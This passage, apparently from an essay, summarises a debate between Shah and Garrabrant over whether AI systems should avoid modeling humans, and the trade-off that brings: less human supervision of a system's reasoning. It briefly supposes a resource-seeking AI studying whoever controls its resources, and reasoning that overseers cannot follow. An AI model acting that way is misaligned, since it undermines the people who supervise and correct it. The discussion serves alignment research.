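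The loss of oversight may be more serious. If people supervise a system's reasoning, the system will tend to learn about them, so developers who want to keep it from modeling humans have to give up much of that supervision. Shah thought such supervision could make AI much safer. A system that learned to reason without it might reason in ways nobody could follow, and Garrabrant agreed that this was a risk.

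Shah considered the plan without human models somewhat less risky while a system was only a little more capable than people, but much more frightening once it was more capable than that. A system seeking more resources would have a reason to study whoever controlled them, and it might learn about people very quickly. He guessed that the plan based on human supervision was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant gave his own plan, which avoided human models, only a small chance of being enough by itself. He still wanted more people to study it, because the two plans could fail for different reasons and hardly anyone was working on his.

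They agreed on more than this suggests. Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering instead of sales and marketing, and a coolant search is that kind of task. The engineer could let the system learn only from thermometers and corrosion tests, and have chemists examine each recipe before anyone used it. This would keep most human information out of the system, but if it reached a good recipe by bad reasoning, nobody would correct the reasoning before it tried the next one.
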